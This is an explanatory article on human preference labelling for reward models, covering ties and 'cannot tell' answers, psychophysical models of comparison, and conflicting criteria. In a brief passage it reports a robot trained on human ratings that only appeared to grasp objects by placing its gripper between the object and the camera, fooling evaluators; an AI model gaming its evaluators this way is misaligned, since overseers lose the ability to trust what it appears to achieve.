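# Hard-to-compare clips in human preference labelling: why raters cannot choose, and what to do with "no preference" answers

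## How people compare pairs of clips to train a reward model

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called a reward. Over many attempts, the training algorithm shifts the agent's behaviour towards whatever earns more reward. Someone has to supply the rule that turns behaviour into rewards. A video game already has such a rule in its score, but tasks like clearing a table or scrambling an egg have no built-in score. When an engineer writes a rough rule for such a task, the agent often earns a high reward and still does the job badly.

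Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces a hand-written reward rule with human judgement. A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and says which is better. A program uses hundreds or thousands of these answers to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores each moment of behaviour, and the agent trains on those scores. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) recommends comparisons for tasks that people can neither demonstrate nor score step by step, such as controlling a simulated body that has many joints and does not resemble a human's.

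This method depends on people being able to choose between two clips, and for some pairs they cannot. The clips may look alike, be equally good, or each be better in a different way. Whoever runs the labelling has to decide whether to accept answers such as "equal" or "cannot tell", and what the reward model should learn from them.

### The labelling loop

Researchers had trained agents on human ratings and rankings for years before Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought the idea into deep reinforcement learning, where large neural networks represent both the agent's behaviour and the reward. Some of the earlier systems asked people to compare whole runs and relied on features that an engineer had picked by hand. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one or two seconds and no hand-picked features in their video games, and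 most later work descends from their procedure. It goes round in a loop:

1. The agent acts in its environment, at first more or less at random, and software records what it does.
2. The software cuts short stretches out of the recording. Each stretch is a segment, or clip. Two segments shown together, with the question which is better, make a pair, or query.
3. A person, the rater, watches both clips and answers.
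4. A program refits the reward model to the answers collected so far.
5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to earn as much as it can of the reward that the model predicts. The agent's behaviour changes, and the new behaviour supplies new clips.

Formally, a segment is a sequence of observations and actions, but the rater sees only a video of it, which doesn't show everything in the sequence. For example, the simulated robots in these experiments are normally penalized for using large torques at their joints. Viewers can't see torque, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty. The two clips in a pair also tend to start from different situations, so a rater may have to compare a robot in mid-stride with one already on the floor.

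This training takes little human effort. Contractors took three to five seconds to compare an average pair, and the experiments with human raters used 700 answers for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the work, describes a one-legged simulated robot that learned to do backflips from about 900 answers. Giving those answers took the evaluator less than an hour, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward rule for backflips by hand, but it produced a clumsier flip.

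It is important to repeat the loop with new pairs as the agent improves. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their answers at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the task. On the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys. To choose new pairs, the original method fits several reward models at once and shows raters the pairs for which the models' predictions differ most. The same loop is now used for language models. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes it with two written answers to one prompt in place of two clips, and with the same formula linking rewards to choices.

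### From answers to rewards

Raters give choices but the agent needs numbers, so the method has to assume a relationship between raters' choices and the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a segment or a whole run. Suppose a reward model gives the four moments of one clip rewards of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 1, and gives each of the four moments of another clip 0.5. The returns are 4 and 2, and the difference between them, called the return gap, is 2.

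The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns a return gap into a probability. Write R₁ and R₂ for the returns of the first and second clip:

P(first preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

A return gap of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 that the rater prefers the first clip. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, and a gap of −2 gives 0.12. Chess ratings work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings determining the predicted chance that one beats the other.

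The formula uses only the difference between the two clips' total rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every moment doesn't change this difference when the clips are the same length, so the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to an average of zero. The size of the difference reflects how reliably raters pick one clip over the other.

To fit the reward model, the program compares these probabilities with what raters answered. It stores each answer as a pair of weights (μ₁, μ₂), with (1, 0) for "first is better" and (0, 1) for "second is better", and adjusts the reward model to make the cross-entropy loss, added up over all answers, as small as possible:

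loss = −[ μ₁ ln P(first preferred) + μ₂ ln P(second preferred) ]

If the reward model predicts a return 2 higher for the first clip, an answer choosing that clip adds 0.13 to the loss, while an answer choosing the second adds 2.13. Fitting the model therefore widens gaps that match the raters' answers and narrows or reverses those that do not.

The assumption that people compare sums of reward is the weak point. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) call the sum over a segment its "partial return" and argue that raters also care about what is likely to happen after the clip ends. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash, so there is no penalty yet. In the other clip, a car escapes a likely crash with a scrape and receives a small penalty. The first clip has the higher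 return, but hardly anyone would prefer it. They also describe two clips from a task that deducts one point per step. Both have a return of −2, although one contains only good moves and the other only bad ones.

Knox and colleagues propose replacing the sum with regret, a measure of how far a clip departs from the best possible decisions. In a simple grid-world driving task, regret predicted people's choices better than the sum did, though most work since has kept the sum. Raters may therefore have a preference when the return gap is zero, and may hesitate when it is large.

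### Four answers and how to store them

Christiano and colleagues let raters say that the left clip was better, that the right clip was better, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. When a rater chose a clip, the label put all the weight on it, as described above. When a rater called the clips equally good, the label was (0.5, 0.5), which split the weight equally. When a rater could not compare the clips, the researchers left the comparison out of the database.

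A half label pushes the reward model to give the two clips the same return, whereas an omitted pair has no effect. The loss for a half label is lowest, at 0.69, when the returns are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 in either direction. The Bradley-Terry model does not allow ties, and Knox and colleagues make this explicit by assigning "no preference" a probability of zero (extensions that do allow ties have existed since the 1960s). A half label therefore treats "equal" as a 50% chance of preferring either clip, so two raters who both call a pair equal contribute exactly as much to the loss as two raters who firmly disagree about it.

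It is less clear how much ties help. In some of the experiments, a program replaced the rater and compared clips by their true score. In Atari games both clips often scored zero, so the program recorded a tie. Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that such ties still provide information for training the reward model as long as they are not too common. This is plausible, but the paper's ablation experiments, which remove one component of the method at a time, don't test it.

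The fit also assumes that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which turns a probability P from the formula into 0.9P + 0.05. A return gap of 2 then gives a probability of 0.84 instead of 0.88, and no gap gives more than 0.95. This adjustment allows for people sometimes pressing the wrong key even when the choice is obvious. Without it, a single mistake on an obvious pair would produce a huge loss. The adjustment doesn't account for indifference, because it assumes the same rate of random answers however hard the clips are to compare.

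### What "no preference" can mean

Consider a household robot and a rater who cannot choose between two clips of it.

In the first pair, each clip shows the robot wiping a table. In one, it presses hard enough to scratch the varnish, but the arm's movement looks the same in both, so the rater cannot see this important difference.

In another pair, the robot puts a mug away on the left side of the shelf in one clip and on the right side in the other. The rater sees the difference but has no preference, since either place is fine.

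In a third pair of clips, the robot carries a tray of full glasses across the room. It spills a little in the first clip, and spills nothing but takes twice as long in the second. The rater can see everything that happens and would not call the clips equal, but cannot say which is better without knowing how much a spill matters compared with a delay.

A closer camera might help raters choose between the table clips, but it wouldn't help with the mug or the tray. An instruction such as "spills matter more than speed" would help only with the tray. The training targets should also differ. A half label is right for the mug, but for the table it would teach the reward model that scratching the varnish doesn't matter, if the model has access to the force, which the video doesn't show.

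Raters don't always hesitate when a difference is hidden from them. OpenAI reports that evaluators approved of a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but only appeared to, because it had learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera.

The four answers available to raters in 2017 do not match these cases. Christiano and colleagues, who print their instructions in full, told raters to answer "tie" when the clips "look about the same", which covers both the mug and the table. Raters were to answer "can't tell" when they did not understand the clips or found them hard to evaluate. For a task of balancing a pendulum, they were told to expect many ties where the pendulum has fallen and many "can't tells" where it has swung off the edge of the screen. Raters cannot see the pendulum when it is off the screen, but these comparisons get the same answer as the tray of glasses, and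 all "can't tell" comparisons are then discarded.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, also allow four outcomes: preference for the first, preference for the second, indifference and incomparability. They attribute incomparability either to incomplete information, an unclear request or an inconsistent rater, or to a real conflict the rater perceives between objectives, such as speed and safety in driving. Practical methods discard both kinds without distinguishing them. Drago and colleagues want to keep the second kind because it shows where the objectives conflict.

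Other authors use the same words for other things. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a set of benchmark tasks for these methods, call a pair "incomparable" when neither clip shows the desired behaviour. Later they describe the same rule as skipping clips with similar behaviour. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, use "indistinguishability" for similar clips that raters mislabel. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, call such pairs "ambiguous".

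| Source | Word | What it covers there | Treatment in fitting the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | incomparable, "can't tell" | Pairs the rater cannot compare or does not understand | Leave out |
| Lee and colleagues | incomparable | Pairs in which neither clip shows the desired behaviour | Leave out |
| Mu and colleagues, *S-EPOA* | indistinguishable | Similar clips that raters often mislabel | Require a choice |
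| Mu and colleagues, *CLARIFY* | ambiguous | Clips too similar to compare | Leave out |
| Drago and colleagues | incomparable | Pairs in which neither clip is better on every objective | Keep as a separate label |

From here on, an ambiguous pair is any pair on which a rater has no clear preference, whatever the cause. It is indistinguishable if the rater cannot perceive the relevant difference (the table), equal if the rater perceives both clips well and judges them equally good (the mug), and incomparable if the rater can neither rank the clips nor call them equal, usually because criteria conflict (the tray). The pair with the pendulum that has left the screen counts as indistinguishable. A forced choice is a question that accepts only "first is better" or "second is better". A no-preference option is any other answer offered, such as "equal", "cannot tell" or "skip".

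Methods also differ in how they treat hard-to-compare pairs. Mu and colleagues point out in *CLARIFY* that a competing method, LiRE, gives a half label to pairs with a very small return gap, while their own leaves those pairs out of reward learning. A half label trains the reward model to score the two clips equally, whereas a pair that is left out has no effect on it. Anyone setting up a labelling effort has to decide, usually before rating begins, which pairs raters should see, which answers they can give, and how those answers will be used.

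## Why similar clips are hard to tell apart

In some pairs, one clip really is better, but the rater misses the difference, or notices it on one viewing and misses it on the next. Psychologists studied such failures by having people compare lifted weights, shades of grey and samples of handwriting, long before anyone used comparisons to train robots. Their models predict how often a person will pick the better of two items. The models also distinguish between how similar two clips look and how close they are in value, two things that writers on preference learning often treat as one.

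### A noisy impression of each clip

When someone compares the same two handwriting samples on several occasions, their answers vary. Thurstone (1927) concluded from this in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* that an item makes a slightly different impression each time it is viewed. These impressions are scattered around a typical value in a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, and the person picks whichever item made the larger impression at that moment.

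For clips, write S₁ and S₂ for the typical impressions of how good each clip is, and σ₁ and σ₂ for the standard deviations of the scatter, or noise, around them. Write r for the correlation between the two noises, meaning how far the rater tends to misjudge both clips in the same direction on the same viewing. Thurstone's law then gives

P(first preferred) = Φ( (S₁ − S₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂) )

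where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions.

Suppose each clip has a noise of 1 and the noises are independent (r = 0), so the square root is about 1.41. If the first clip is truly better by 0.2, the rater picks it with probability Φ(0.14), or 56%. The probability rises to Φ(0.71), or 76%, if the clip is better by 1, and to 92% if it is better by 2.

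Repeating the question helps, but the number of answers needed rises steeply as the difference between the clips shrinks. At a true difference of 1, a majority vote among nine independent answers picks the better clip about 96% of the time. At a difference of 0.2, it takes roughly 210 answers to reach 95%. If the video doesn't show the difference at all, as with the robot that presses hard enough to scratch the table, collecting more answers won't help.

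With only one answer per pair, a study designer cannot tell this kind of noise from a difference in taste. The designer can separate them by showing some pairs to the same rater twice, with the sides swapped. A rater who picks a different clip the second time is probably near the limit of what he or she can see, while two raters who each stick to opposite answers have different tastes. Thurstone considered such differences when he extended his law from one observer to a group. He thought the extension was safe provided the group was not split by prejudices about particular features of the specimens.

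The simplest version of Thurstone's model, Case V, gives every item the same amount of noise. The Bradley-Terry model makes much the same assumption, with a logistic curve in place of the normal one. Real clips probably differ in noise, since a robot walking past a fixed camera is easier to judge than a tangle of limbs on the floor. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens, each with 1.5 times the noise of the one before. If the noise of the first is 1, the second is better than the first by 1, and the third is better than the second by 1.5. People notice both differences equally often, in 71% of comparisons, so a program that fitted the Bradley-Terry model to each pair would find the same return gap in both. An unusually noisy clip can be identified because raters answer inconsistently about it whichever clip appears beside it.

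### Just-noticeable differences

In Thurstone's account, the chance of a correct answer rises smoothly from 50% as the difference between two clips grows, with no sharp line below which clips look the same. Researchers therefore define the just-noticeable difference as the difference at which raters reach a chosen success rate, commonly 75%. If the noise in judging each clip is independent and has a standard deviation of 1, that difference is 0.95. Below it, raters still do better than guessing, and a rater who reports seeing no difference may pick the better clip slightly more than half the time when forced to choose.

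Thurstone's law covers only experiments that allow two answers. It assumes that the rater names a winner however small the difference in impression, which Thurstone conceded was "probably not absolutely correct" for very small differences. A natural extension lets the rater answer "equal" whenever the two impressions fall within some margin of each other. With a margin of 0.5 and the same noise as before, the rater would answer "equal" 28% of the time for a truly equal pair and 22% of the time for a pair with a true difference of 1. Under these assumptions, a single "equal" is very weak evidence about whether the clips are equally good. It is stronger evidence when the comparison is less noisy.

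The just-noticeable difference also tends to grow with the size of the things compared. According to Weber's law, it is a roughly constant percentage of that size, so a 100-gram difference that is obvious between two light parcels goes unnoticed between two heavy suitcases. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone treats the amount of noise as vital to testing Weber's law, because noise determines which differences people notice.

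Rewards for simulated robots often don't reflect how easily a rater can see a difference. If a robot earns reward in proportion to the distance it covers, clips in which it covers 0.2 and 0.5 metres have the same return gap as clips in which it covers 5.0 and 5.3, but the second pair is much harder to compare by eye. A designer who knows the distances can check for this by grouping pairs with the same return gap and seeing whether raters hesitate more when both robots move fast.

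### Looking alike and being equally good

Two clips can look alike but differ greatly in value, or look different but be equally good. The household robot example shows both cases.

| | Small difference in value | Large difference in value |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar appearance** | The robot carries a mug to the shelf along almost the same path in both clips, and sets it down safely each time. | The robot reaches for the shelf in the same way in both clips, but in one it leaves the mug half over the edge. |
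| **Different appearance** | The robot wipes the table with circular strokes of its left arm in one clip and straight strokes of its right arm in the other. The table ends up equally clean. | The robot wipes the table in one clip and knocks a glass off it in the other. |

Only the pairs in the left column are close in value. A rater who notices where the mug stands will easily choose between the clips in the top right pair, and their similarity may even help, because there are no other differences to distract the rater.

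In 1969, the psychologists Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo tested this effect of similarity by showing pairs of rectangles to prison inmates in Michigan and rewarding them for picking the one with the larger area. The ten rectangles came in five sizes and two shapes, one five times as high as it was wide and the other 1.5 times. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) reports that the inmates were right 85% of the time when the rectangles had similar shapes, and 67% of the time when the same difference in area separated rectangles of different shapes. Because area is a matter of fact, the experimenters could hold the true difference fixed and change only the shape.

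Correlated noise reproduces the effect in Thurstone's model. Similar clips share features, and a feature that misleads the rater about one of them is likely to mislead in the same direction about the other. If the camera angle makes the robot look slower than it is, for example, it does so in both clips and the error cancels. With a noise of 1 per clip and a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the difference falls from 1.41 to 0.63, and the rater does much better on the same true differences:

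| True difference in value | Correct answers, independent noise | Correct answers, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no better clip) | (no better clip) |
| 0.2 | 56% | 62% |
| 1 | 76% | 94% |

The just-noticeable difference drops from 0.95 to 0.43. Tversky and Russo's percentages suggest a similarly strong correlation. If impressions of differently shaped rectangles are independent, the correlation between impressions of similarly shaped ones must be 0.82 to raise the percentage from 67% to 85%.

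Thurstone put the correlation into his law with two other effects in mind. An observer in a generous mood would overrate both specimens, and one fine specimen makes the other look worse by contrast. He considered it safe to set the correlation to zero for complicated items such as handwriting. Later work connected the correlation with similarity. In a family of models described by He and Natenzon, the chance of choosing an option depends on the difference in value divided by a distance between the options. They show that Thurstone's law with correlated noise belongs to this family. *Similarity and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) builds on the same idea for products with several features, lotteries and delayed payments, and reports that its measures of difficulty predict errors and inconsistency in experimental choices.

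Does a greater distance between two options make choosing easier or harder, then? It depends on the kind of distance, which He and Natenzon (2023), in *Random Choice and Differentiation*, split into two parts. Vertical distance, v, is proportional to the difference in value. Horizontal distance, h, covers everything else that sets the options apart. The chance of choosing the first option is then

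P(first preferred) = F( v / √(v² + h²) )

where F is an increasing function with F(0) = ½. Raising v always makes the better option easier to pick, and raising h always makes it harder. For the clips of table wiping, v would reflect how clean the table gets, while h would reflect which arm the robot uses and how it moves it. They fitted a version of this model to 3,744 of Tversky and Russo's trials. For two rectangles of the same shape, the estimated horizontal distance was 0.053. For a pair with the same difference in area but different shapes it was 0.269, about five times as large.

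The rectangles also show a weakness in the Bradley-Terry model. In one set of three, the left rectangle is slightly larger than the other two, which are equal in area. People chose the left rectangle 85% of the time over the one of similar shape and 67% of the time over the one of different shape, but split evenly between the two equal ones. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can produce all three percentages, because two items that split evenly must have the same score and therefore the same odds against a third. A model fitted to equal numbers of answers on the three pairs would predict 78% and 74% instead of 85% and 67%. It would also give the rectangle of different shape a higher score than the equally large one of similar shape, and a 57% chance of being chosen over it. A reward model fitted to clips could similarly assign value to a visual feature only because it makes comparisons harder.

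Medin, Goldstone and Markman (1995) describe a broader version of this problem in a review that covers research on both similarity and choice. Early theories in both fields assumed that people convert whatever they see into a "common currency" such as utility. A reward model's score is a common currency in this sense. Experiments soon showed that these early theories left much behaviour unexplained.

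Similar clips are hard to compare in practice, and the simplest explanation is that they usually have similar value. An agent that moves in nearly the same way twice tends to earn nearly the same reward. The rater hesitates because the difference in value is small, but attributes the difficulty to the clips' resemblance.

In *CLARIFY*, Mu and colleagues conflate similar appearance with similar performance. They say that people struggle to tell highly similar clips apart, but they aim to learn a map that places clips with similar performance close together. Their method pulls two clips together when a rater has called them too similar to compare, and pushes them apart when the rater has stated a preference. Distance on the map therefore reflects how easily raters choose, which depends on both appearance and performance. A program that discarded pairs for visual resemblance alone would lose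 the pair with the mug half over the edge, from which a reward model could learn what matters about putting a mug away.

The rectangles are a favourable case for similarity, however, because they stood still and the inmates knew that only area mattered. In a video, the decisive event may last a fraction of a second in one corner of the picture, and when everything else matches, a rater may conclude that the clips are identical before spotting it. Similarity then makes the choice harder by making the difference easier to miss, an effect that Thurstone's model with correlated noise leaves out. A designer can test for this by telling raters where to look. If they then agree at once, they had overlooked a visible difference. If they still can't choose, the difference is too small to see, too small to matter, or missing from the video.

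### Practical causes

The way a labelling effort presents its clips can add difficulty that has nothing to do with the agent's behaviour.

Very short clips are hard to compare because they give raters little context. Christiano and colleagues found that raters needed a while just to understand the situation in a short clip, whereas for longer clips the time to answer grew roughly linearly with clip length. They chose the shortest length for which this held, one to two seconds. On the simulated robot tasks, they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results with single frames. The reward model learned more from each longer clip, but less per frame. A designer can find the lower limit by shortening the clips until raters stop answering faster, because below that length they spend most of their time working out what they are looking at.

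Comparing two videos also strains memory. If the clips play one after the other, the rater has to remember the first while watching the second, and that memory can fade or shift, which makes the judgement of the first clip noisier. Playing them side by side, as the "left" and "right" answers in Christiano and colleagues' instructions imply, removes the delay but makes the rater look back and forth between two moving pictures. Answers that depend on the order of the clips are a sign of a memory problem. If raters favour whichever clip comes second, even after the designer swaps the order, they are responding to position. Frequent replays of the first clip also suggest a memory problem.

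Raters have watched people walk all their lives, but they have no practice at judging a one-legged hopping robot. Christiano and colleagues' contractors didn't know the simulated robots and received only a one- or two-sentence description of each task. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the researchers asked them to prefer clips in which it was "standing upright". The agent trained on their answers clearly outperformed one trained by a program that compared the clips by their true reward. Christiano and colleagues attributed this to upright posture being useful to reward. Giving raters something visible to look for in an unfamiliar body may also have helped, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations. As new raters get used to an unfamiliar body over their first batches, their answers become more consistent and closer to an experienced rater's.

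Some clips make sense only to someone who saw what came before. In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour, so the value of a hop depends on which cubes still need changing. Agents trained on human answers never got past the first level. When a program answered from the game's score instead, the agents learned slowly but eventually did almost as well as with ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Q\*bert may be confusing and hard to evaluate. The difference in results fits this explanation, since the program did not need to understand the clips. However, there was only one run with human answers, and contractors' errors or uneven pace could also have contributed. A designer who suspects missing context can add the preceding few seconds to a sample of pairs. If raters who had answered "cannot tell"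 now choose, missing context was the problem.

Pairs from the start of training often show two failures. The rater may have to judge which of two robots twitching on the floor looks more promising. The clips can look quite different and still both be worthless. Christiano and colleagues collected answers fastest at the beginning, roughly halving the rate each time the agent's total experience doubled. That schedule gives the agent a usable reward early, but it also concentrates the raters' work on the agent's worst behaviour. If early failures cause the no-preference answers, those answers will become rarer as the agent improves. If they stay equally common throughout training, the designer should look for another cause.

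Raters also get tired. Comparing clips for a single Atari game took about five hours. After several hundred similar clips, a rater may stop looking for small differences or start pressing the same key every time. The clearest test is to include the same few pairs with an obvious answer in every session. If raters make more mistakes on these pairs towards the end of a session, that indicates fatigue, because the clips have not changed. An increase in "equal" answers is weaker evidence, since the agent's behaviour may have become less varied.

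### Why answers slow down near a tie

Thurstone's model treats an impression as a single draw, but a rater can keep looking. Psychologists describe this with evidence accumulation models. The best known is the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978 for experiments on memory. In this model, the rater takes in noisy evidence about which clip is better and keeps a running total, which rises with evidence for the first clip and falls with evidence for the second. The rater answers when the total reaches an upper or lower boundary.

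The average speed at which the total moves is the drift. On an easy pair the drift is strong, and the total soon reaches the correct boundary. On a pair near a tie the drift is close to zero and the total wanders until noise alone carries it to one side. Such answers therefore take longer and are closer to a coin toss. Write v for the drift and place the boundaries at a and −a, with the unit of time chosen so that the noise has a variance of 1 per unit. Then

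P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows from zero. At v = 0 the average time is a². The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a return gap of 2av, so the drift-diffusion model makes the same prediction about choices and adds one about time. With a = 1, it gives:

| Return gap | Chance of choosing the better clip | Average decision time |
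|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no better clip) | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Choices are more informative when the gap between clips is small, and response times are more informative when it is large. As the gap grows from 0 to 1, the chance of choosing the better clip rises from 50% to 73%, while the response time hardly changes. At gaps of 4 and 8, raters choose the better clip almost every time, but they answer twice as fast at 8. Data that records only choices can therefore hardly distinguish a strong preference from an overwhelming one.

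Shen Li and colleagues used this in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024). In the model, the average choice (1 for the first option, −1 for the second) divided by the average decision time equals v/a, so the two averages give an estimate of preference strength. They found that response times helped most on pairs with strong preferences, which is consistent with the table. In simulations based on three existing datasets of human choices, none involving clips of robots, their method learned preferences faster than one that used choices alone.

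Response times from real labelling are harder to interpret than the model's. The times that Christiano and colleagues report include watching the clips and working out what they show, as well as deciding between them. Raters also differ in caution, which the model represents as wider or narrower boundaries, so a designer has to compare each rater's times with that rater's own average. The standard model also has no boundary for "equal". A rater who is allowed to give that answer can label two clips of fallen robots "equal" in a second, and the slowing near a tie may then shrink or vanish.

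A properly measured slow answer can have more than one cause. Drift depends on the difference in value relative to the noise in the comparison. Visual differences can add noise, so raters may take as long to choose between clips that look very different as between clips that are nearly equal in value. Showing the slow pairs again helps to separate distraction from difficulty, since a rater who was distracted should answer quickly the second time. To find out whether a hard pair is close in value or awkward to compare, the designer can show the same behaviour again with the starting position and camera angle matched. If raters then answer faster and agree more often, the mismatch was slowing them down.

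## Pairs that cannot be ranked because criteria conflict

Some pairs are hard to rank even when the camera angles match and the rater is rested. For example, a two-legged robot learning to walk might cross the room fast in clip A but sway as if about to fall, while in clip B it walks slowly and stays upright. The rater can see these differences clearly but can't say which clip is better, because nobody has decided how much swaying is acceptable in exchange for more speed.

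A rater who can't choose between A and B may not consider them equal. Suppose a third clip, A+, shows the robot swaying just as in A but walking visibly faster. The rater immediately prefers A+ to A, yet still can't choose between A+ and B. If the rater had considered A and B equal, they would probably have preferred A+ to B as well.

### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Ruth Chang named this reasoning the small-improvement argument. Applied to the walking robot, it runs:

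1. The rater prefers neither A nor B.
2. The rater prefers A+ to A.
3. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. (If two parcels weigh the same, a parcel heavier than one is heavier than the other.)
4. The rater would then prefer A+ to B.
5. The rater does not prefer A+ to B, so A and B are not equally good. By step 1, neither is better.

The argument was in use before it got its name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (revised by Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh in 2025) traces it to a hint in Leonard Savage's 1954 work and a full version from 1958, which R. Duncan Luce credited to Howard Raiffa. In Joseph Raz's 1986 example, a person chooses between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one.

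A designer can also use this argument to tell equal pairs from incomparable ones. When the mug can go on either side of the shelf, the rater picks the left if the robot sets it down slightly more gently there. After a similarly small improvement to one of the walking clips, the rater still cannot choose between them.

### Limited perception can produce the same answers

Raters may be unable to choose between two clips because the clips differ too little on a single scale, and a designer has to rule this out before concluding that the criteria conflict. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, studied preferences in which a person can be indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but not between A and C, and tied them to just-noticeable differences. In the simplest case, every option has a value on a single scale, and a person prefers one option to another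 only if its value is higher by more than some threshold. Luce called such an ordering a semiorder.

If the threshold is 1 and A, B and A+ have values of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, the rater notices that A+ is better than A because the difference of 1.2 exceeds the threshold. B differs from each of the others by only 0.6, so the rater reports no preference between B and either of them. These answers match the ones about the walking robot, even though no criteria conflict here. B is better than A and A+ is better than B, but the rater misses both differences.

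The improvement must therefore be noticeable, since otherwise the rater reports no preference three times and the test is uninformative. A barely noticeable improvement is not enough, because A and A+ can be up to two thresholds apart while B is within one threshold of each. To rule out a semiorder, the designer needs an improvement with two noticeable steps, so that the rater prefers an intermediate clip to A and prefers A+ to that clip. If the rater notices both steps and still can't rank B against either A or A+, the answers do not fit any semiorder.

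Even this test assumes that unlike clips are as easy to compare as similar ones. Work on rectangles by He and Natenzon suggests they are not, so the threshold for A against B may be several times the threshold for A against A+. The designer can allow for this by making the improvement larger, or by checking whether the rater reliably identifies which clip is faster and which is steadier. A rater who gets both right every time can see the differences well enough, so must be having trouble weighing speed against steadiness.

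### Four explanations of the missing preference

Philosophers and economists have given several accounts of the rater's state of mind when it is neither a preference nor a judgement of equality.

The simplest explanation is that the two options have no ranking. Raz took this view of the two careers. Economists call such preferences incomplete, because standard utility theory assumes that a person can rank any two options or call them equal. In 1962, Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without this assumption. If he and Raz are right about cases like the walking robot, more viewing time will not produce a preference, because the rater has no fixed rate for trading speed against steadiness.

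Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, thinks this concedes too much. She argues that two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equal, a fourth relation she calls being "on a par". Suppose the robot in clip A is slowed down step by step until it sways and barely moves. Everyone would rank the slowed clip below B. Each step back towards A changes only the speed, and only a little. Chang finds it implausible that a small change in one respect could make two comparable clips incomparable, so she concludes that A and B are comparable. Critics dispute the principle about small changes, which seems open to the same objection as the argument that removing one hair never makes a person bald.

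John Broome and others offer a rival explanation: "better" is vague in the way "bald" is. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't help. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that A is better than B. On this view, one of the ordinary relations holds between the clips, but it is indeterminate which. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, points out that the argument does not distinguish this indeterminacy from incomparability proper. Broome also tried to show that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability, but his proof relies on what he calls the collapsing principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several published counterexamples to it.

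Finally, the rater may have a preference but not have worked it out yet. Someone who has never had to weigh swaying against speed might reach a stable answer after a hundred pairs, or after learning that the robot will carry hot soup. In that case, the first premise of the argument is false, because one clip is better by the rater's own standards.

The designer of a labelling effort can test this last possibility. If practice or a few minutes' thought leads the rater to an answer, and the answer stays the same a week later, the rater either already had a preference or formed one through the practice. The difference matters little for the reward model. The other three explanations are hard to distinguish from one another using a rater's answers alone, but they all make "equal" the wrong label for the pair.

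### Experiments on putting off a choice

Psychologists have studied the same hesitation by letting people decline to choose. In *Choice under Conflict* (1992), Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir proposed that people put off a decision more often when each option is better on a different criterion.

*Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) describes experiments in which people could choose one of two options or ask for another. In one, they could take one of two gambles or pay $1 to add another, drawn at random from a list they had already read. One group saw a 65% chance of $15 and a 30% chance of $35, so each gamble was better on one criterion. Another group saw a 65% chance of $15 and a 65% chance of $14. A parallel experiment used student apartments that differed in rent and distance from campus. On average, people asked for another option 64% of the time when the criteria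 conflicted and 40% of the time when one option was plainly better. The better option in each easy pair was also in the conflicting pair, so people who wanted the highest value had no extra reason to keep looking when the criteria conflicted.

Another experiment asked three groups of students whether they would buy a CD player in a one-day sale or wait to learn more.

| Players on offer | Buy one | Wait |
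|---|---|---|
| A popular Sony for $99 | 66% | 34% |
| The Sony for $99 and a top-of-the-line Aiwa for $169 | 54% | 46% |
| The Sony for $99 and an inferior Aiwa for $105 | 76% | 24% |

Adding an attractive alternative made students less likely to buy anything, and adding a poor one seems to have made them more likely to buy.

Conflict between price and quality is one explanation, but the two good players may also have been close in overall appeal. Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, tried to separate these explanations. He offered 190 students products such as loudspeakers and laptops, either one at a time or in pairs. Adding a second, equally attractive product raised the share who bought nothing by 11 percentage points on average. Conflict should cause more deferral when products differ on four features than when they differ on two, but the difference was not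 significant. Adding an inferior product raised purchases by 14 points. The pattern held in a second study, in which all 300 participants first looked through the same five products, so that the groups would not form different ideas of what else was available.

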